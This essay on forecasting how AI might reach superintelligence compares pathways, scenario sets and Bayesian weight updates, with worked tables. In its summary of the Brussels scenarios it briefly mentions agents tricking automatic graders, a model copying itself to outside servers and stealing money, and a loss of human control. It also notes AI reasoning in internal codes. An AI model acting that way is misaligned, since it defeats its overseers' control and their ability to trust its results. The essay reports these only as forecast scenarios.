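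A forecast's time horizon matters as much as its wording. Fisher and Severini note that the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his analysis of AI's effects to ten years, and forecasts about mechanisms are probably useful over a shorter period. In about three years, reasoning models went from a combination few forecasters had considered to the main way of solving hard problems. A claim that a particular method will still be the leading one in 2036 spans several such periods. If each three-year period has a 40% chance of bringing a method that displaces it, the method has a 0.6³, or 22%, chance of still leading after nine years, however well it works today.

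## Weighing the pathways and revising the weights

If raising one pathway's probability is to lower the others, the forecaster must ask a question that has only one pathway as its answer. Genewein and colleagues stress that their four pathways can run in parallel. Someone could reasonably think that scaling has a 90% chance of playing a significant part, self-improvement 80%, groups of systems 70% and a new method 50%. These figures are consistent even though they add up to 290%, but they don't show which pathway matters most, and evidence for one needn't lower the others.

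Forecasters can ask which pathway will contribute most to the final step from human-level AI to superintelligence, if developers complete that step by 2045. Each future then counts for exactly one pathway, so the probabilities add up to 100%. The condition excludes biological routes and futures without superintelligence, which need separate forecasts.

One test for "contribute most" is to imagine holding a single input fixed from the day AI reaches human level, and to ask how much longer superintelligence would take. Suppose the step takes three years, but would have taken eight if AI's share of research had stayed at its starting level, five if training compute had stayed fixed, and four if the number of running copies had. Self-improvement then contributed most. Nobody can rerun history to check, but the test clarifies what people disagree about.

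Some cases need a further rule. Suppose AI systems doing research discover a new network design that proves decisive for reaching superintelligence. If human researchers would have found it a few months later, most of the credit goes to the new method. If they would have needed twenty years, holding AI's share of research fixed would delay superintelligence about as much as giving up the design, so the forecaster has to decide in advance which pathway gets the credit.

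The weights can also move together. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong form of scepticism, which holds that present systems can't reach human level or invent the designs that would. A forecaster who becomes more convinced of this should lower the weights on both scaling and self-improvement, and raise the weight on people finding a new method first.

### A single detailed story

A forecast of the path can be a single story, a set of scenarios or a probability distribution. A story is the easiest to read but the least likely to come true, because the details that make it vivid can only lower its probability (the *conjunction problem*). If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

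Professional forecasters make this mistake too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of them how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario required an invasion as well as a break.

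*AI 2027* shows how the problem affects a careful forecast. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a personal essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the scenario's writers built it by repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. The essay calls the result "unrealistically smooth", because real projects run into wars, tariffs and scandals. Adding a war would make the scenario less smooth, but also less likely to come true, since that particular war probably won't happen.

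The ten-step example shows why both are true. Suppose the 10% chance at each step is the chance of a setback that delays the story but doesn't end it. The story without setbacks has a probability of 35%, while the story with a single setback at the fourth step has a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 4%. The story without setbacks is nine times as likely as any other single story, but there is still a 65% chance of at least one setback. Setbacks can also add more time than lucky breaks save. On the forecasting platforms cited in the essay, the most likely date for AGI was around the end of 2027, but the median was in 2031.

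Critics sometimes make the opposite mistake: they multiply the probabilities of the steps in a story, get a small number, and conclude that its ending is unlikely. That follows only if no other route leads to the same ending. *Why did you pick this setup?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, concedes that any exact guess about the path is probably wrong and describes the book's own story as one arbitrary route among many. This is a fair defence of the ending, but it means the story can't be claimed as a forecast of the path.

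A detailed story is still a good test of whether the parts of a forecast fit together. The MIRI essay goes through *AI 2027* month by month and finds two hidden dependencies. In March 2027 the fictional AI begins to reason in internal codes instead of words. The essay's author thinks this would take an algorithmic breakthrough to train efficiently, so a story about self-improvement also relies on a new method. The author also expects a growing share of compute to be needed to combine the work of so many AI workers, which the story leaves out.

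The same exercise can expose weak policies. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. A forecaster can test each pathway the same way. If nobody can write a believable account of how groups of AI systems would reach superintelligence without better models, that pathway deserves less weight.

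### A set of scenarios

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes scenario planning as a family of methods for judging strategies across several plausible futures. The planner needs to know how each strategy would perform in each future, but not which future is most likely.

A full example comes from Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, who wrote five scenarios for a Brussels think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. Between August 2024 and April 2025, the team proceeded roughly as follows:

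1. They listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, and kept nine that seemed fairly independent of one another.
2. They turned each factor into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast. Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers.
3. They discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. One rule excluded an arms race without automated AI research. A rule like this fixes two of the nine answers, so it removes a quarter of the combinations.
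4. They grouped the rest into about ten storylines and revised these with comments from 20 outside experts, none of whom they invited from industry.

The result was five scenarios with two endings each:

| Scenario | What drives or limits AI | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data runs out, agents learn to trick automatic graders, and investors lose interest | Modest but widely useful AI, or mass cyberattacks with freely downloadable models |
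| Big AI | Computing power brings very capable agents that still need supervision, and a few American companies control them | Growth that leaves workers behind, or companies too important for governments to challenge |
| Diplomacy | AI speeds up AI research until a model copies itself to outside servers and steals money | A treaty that licenses advanced AI, or a fragile pause between rivals |
| Arms Race | The United States and China run secret, state-backed projects | War, or an uneasy balance between three blocs |
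| Take-off | AI takes over its own development | Abundance with machines in government, or loss of human control |

The team considered assigning probabilities to the scenarios but decided against it, because they wanted policymakers to think about each future rather than bet on one. The number of scenarios in which something happens is therefore not evidence of how likely it is. AI speeds up its own development in three of the five scenarios (Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), but this doesn't mean self-improvement has a 60% chance of happening. The team also left out a future in which people can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because the other scenarios mattered more to governments.

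The scenarios have a more basic limitation as a forecast of the path. Only two of the nine questions concern what AI can do, and the other seven concern safety, competition and international agreements. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* explains that the scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. A government can use the scenarios to test a law, but they hardly distinguish a path through larger models from one through larger groups of models.

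Events can still count against a scenario that has no assigned probability. In the Plateau scenario, progress has largely stalled by late 2026, but models can finish tasks that take people about a week. In the Take-off scenario, AI has made overall progress about 1.5 times as fast by mid-2026, which is close to METR's estimates for this year.

Other teams choose scenarios by different rules. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, has five narratives that combine six critical uncertainties. GO-Science notes that they aren't mutually exclusive and that the real future will contain parts of each, so nobody could give them probabilities that add up to 100%. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) selects scenarios for variety instead of likelihood. It cites American emergency planning as a warning, because 12 of 15 national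 scenarios involved terrorism and the resulting list of capabilities neglected other threats. A forecaster who writes four scenarios about self-improvement and one about everything else will similarly neglect other possibilities.

### RAND's three archetypes

Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters rather than futures. They describe three archetypes, each with its own view of how AI progresses:

- *Scaling maximalists* expect present designs, more compute and AI-assisted research to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Dario Amodei is their example.
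- *Paradigm shift advocates* think deep learning is a sound foundation but not enough. Those who expect a few targeted improvements to suffice predict AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, while those who expect to need something radically different say the 2050s or later. The group includes Yann LeCun and, at its more sceptical end, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.
- *Economic skeptics* may agree that AGI is near, but expect it to transform the economy only in the 2040s or later.

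The archetypes explain why people who look at the same data disagree, and Sarma and colleagues recommend testing plans against all of them rather than choosing one. But they aren't a list of pathways, so giving each a one-third probability would not produce a forecast of the path. Scaling maximalism combines scaling with self-improvement, which a forecaster has to separate to answer the question about the final step. Economic scepticism concerns what happens after the capability exists, and none of the three is specifically about groups of AI systems.

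### Leaving room for an unlisted pathway

A probability distribution avoids some of these problems. Other people can score it, combine it with different forecasts and revise it by a fixed rule. But its probabilities have to add up to 100%, so the forecaster has to decide how much to leave for pathways nobody has thought of.

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford called this the *problem of unconceived alternatives* in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered, and in the past it often wasn't. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and carry its traits to the next generation. He couldn't have arrived at modern genetics by eliminating the theories of his time, however carefully he compared them.

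Unlisted pathways therefore need some probability, but no one can calculate how much. The amount depends partly on how broad the other categories are. "A new method" already covers every AI design that nobody has imagined, so the unlisted share only has to cover routes that fit none of the four headings. Ten percent is a reasonable guess, but 5% or 20% would be as easy to defend.

It is harder to revise the probability of an unlisted pathway. The forecaster has to estimate how likely the evidence would be if that pathway were the right one, and nobody can do this for a mechanism that hasn't been described. One convention is to give it the average likelihood of the listed pathways, which leaves its share unchanged. This works as long as the listed pathways explain the evidence reasonably well. But suppose an event had only a 2% chance under each of the four listed pathways and it happened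 anyway. If the forecaster gave it a 20% chance under an unlisted pathway, the unlisted share would jump from 10% to 53%. The 20% would be a guess, but the result is a useful warning that the list may be incomplete.

If somebody then proposes a new pathway, its starting weight should come out of the unlisted share. The new pathway shouldn't get credit for predicting the surprise that inspired it, because it's easy to invent a mechanism that fits what has already happened.

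### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster starts with 40% for self-improvement, 25% for scaling, 15% for groups of systems, 10% for a new method and 10% for something unlisted. Over the next year, AI's share of research at the leading companies rises sharply, but AI progress doesn't speed up.

The forecaster now needs the *likelihood* of this result under each pathway, meaning the probability of seeing it if that pathway ends up contributing most. If self-improvement ends up contributing most, automated research should usually speed up progress, so the likelihood is low, say 0.2. The result is still possible in that case because ideas also get harder to find, and Sarma and colleagues warn that more automated research may be needed just to maintain the present pace. Scaling and groups of systems don't depend on faster research, so the forecaster gives them 0.5, and gives the last two pathways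 0.4.

Bayes' rule says to multiply each starting weight by its likelihood and divide by the total:

| Pathway | Starting weight | Likelihood | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | 40% | 0.2 | 0.080 | 22% |
| Scaling | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 35% |
| Groups of systems | 15% | 0.5 | 0.075 | 21% |
| New method | 10% | 0.4 | 0.040 | 11% |
| Unlisted | 10% | 0.4 | 0.040 | 11% |
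| Total | 100% | | 0.360 | 100% |

Self-improvement did badly and loses nearly half its weight. Scaling, its main rival, gains weight as a result and takes the lead, although nothing happened to make scaling itself more promising.

The arithmetic is exact, but the likelihoods are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Assumption | Self-improvement | Scaling | Groups | New method | Unlisted |
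|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 22% | 35% | 21% | 11% | 11% |
| Self-improvement's likelihood is 0.1 | 13% | 39% | 23% | 13% | 13% |
| Self-improvement's likelihood is 0.4 | 36% | 28% | 17% | 9% | 9% |
| The measurement misses a third of speed-ups | 33% | 29% | 17% | 10% | 10% |
| The unlisted likelihood is 1 | 19% | 30% | 18% | 10% | 24% |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

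Scaling overtakes self-improvement only if self-improvement's likelihood is below about 0.31. Two forecasters with the same starting weights and evidence can therefore disagree about which pathway leads, and they should compare likelihoods before arguing about the result. Only the ratios between likelihoods matter, so doubling all of them would leave the revised weights unchanged.

The fourth row allows for imperfect measurement. If the index misses a real speed-up a third of the time, a reading of "no speed-up" becomes more likely under every pathway. Its likelihood rises from 0.2 to 0.47 under self-improvement and from 0.5 to 0.67 under scaling. These values are closer together, so the reading is weaker evidence. For the same reason, three flat months would be much weaker evidence than a flat year.

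Forecasters can also err by counting the same evidence twice. Applying the same likelihoods a second time would cut the weight on self-improvement to 11%. That would be right for a second, independent test, but not for another report about the same companies in the same year.

A speed-up would have raised self-improvement's weight from 40% to 50%. This assumes that the forecaster takes the growing share of AI research for granted, which makes the likelihoods of a speed-up 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. At the outset, the forecaster gave a speed-up a probability of 64% and a flat year 36%. The expected weight was therefore 0.64 × 50% + 0.36 × 22%, which is the original 40%. Anyone who expects the evidence to raise a pathway's weight on average should raise it now.

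METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving faster is closer to this second case. But a speed-up can have other causes, so forecasters shouldn't set its likelihood under the other pathways too low.

All these weights assume that superintelligence arrives by 2045, and the evidence that changes them can also change the chance that it does. Suppose the flat year lowers that chance from 70% to 50%. The overall chance that superintelligence arrives by 2045 mainly through scaling was 0.25 × 0.7 and is now 0.35 × 0.5, which is 17.5% both times. Reporting only that the weight on scaling rose from 25% to 35% would wrongly suggest that this outcome had become more likely.

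### Observations that would change the weights

An observation helps in revising the weights only if it is more likely under some pathways than others. Trends in compute and investment are mostly uninformative in this way, because more compute helps several pathways at once. In the Brussels scenarios, the compute used for the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 a year in Take-off. After one year, compute in the two scenarios differs by a factor of only 1.4, which an outsider estimating a company's compute could easily miss.

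The following observations separate the pathways better:

| Pathway | Would raise its weight | Would lower its weight | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Progress keeps accelerating after AI's share of research levels off | AI's share rises but progress doesn't speed up | Partly: benchmark scores are public, but companies hold the data on research |
| Scaling | A training run costing $10 billion or more, with an otherwise familiar recipe, brings large gains on unfamiliar tasks | Such a run brings little beyond higher scores on familiar tests | Partly: outsiders can test a released model and estimate its cost, but rarely know the recipe |
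| Groups of systems | Many copies of an unchanged model solve problems that one copy can't solve with the same total compute | Larger groups stop improving because members share mistakes or spend their effort on coordination | Yes, for anyone who can afford to run enough copies of a released model |
| New method | A different design matches the leading models with far less data or compute | Present methods overcome the faults that critics call fundamental | Mostly, if researchers publish the method |
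| Unlisted | A large advance that none of the listed pathways explains | The listed pathways account for the main advances over many years | Partly, because explaining an advance may require private data |
| Brain emulation (outside the example) | An emulated animal forms new memories as the living one does | Complete wiring and activity data still don't yield a faithful model of a worm | Yes, because most of the work is academic |

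Groups of systems are the easiest pathway for outsiders to test, because testers don't need to know how a company trained its model. Self-improvement is the hardest, because companies keep the most informative evidence private. Sarma and colleagues list this evidence as internal productivity figures, records of code changes and analyses of the research process, and suggest that a trusted consortium could share it with regulators or independent evaluators.

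Public evidence may also get worse just when self-improvement starts to work. In Take-off, the leading company stops releasing its best model so that it can use the computing power for its own research. When it later publishes a model for anyone to download, that model is five months out of date. A flat trend in public benchmarks would then be weak evidence against self-improvement, and a forecaster should put the likelihood of seeing a flat trend during self-improvement well above 0.2.

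Any single test will also stop being useful as models improve. The Brussels team measured research automation by scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is the score of a strong reference solution. The best model scored 0.75 in 2024, and the team expected the test to stop being informative before scores reached 1.7. They noted that one newer model's result seemed to depend heavily on a single task. Forecasters therefore need several indicators for each pathway, and have to replace them as models reach the top scores.

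### When to reassess

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to set concrete triggers for reassessment. Two of their examples are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Neither has clearly happened yet, but either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines.

They warn against treating such thresholds as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached the top of tests that were supposed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People struggle to choose the right threshold in advance, and then argue about what it means when AI crosses it. For a forecaster, it is better to treat a crossed threshold as a reason to reassess the likelihoods. If AI automates half of AI research, the likelihood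 of the self-improvement pathway shouldn't automatically rise by ten points. The forecaster should check whether progress has sped up, what else could have caused the speed-up, and whether the list of pathways still looks complete.

The forecaster should write down the likelihoods before the result is known, because afterwards it is easy to interpret the evidence as support for whichever pathway one already favoured. Reviews also have to be frequent. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and recommend monitoring about as frequent as in quantitative finance.
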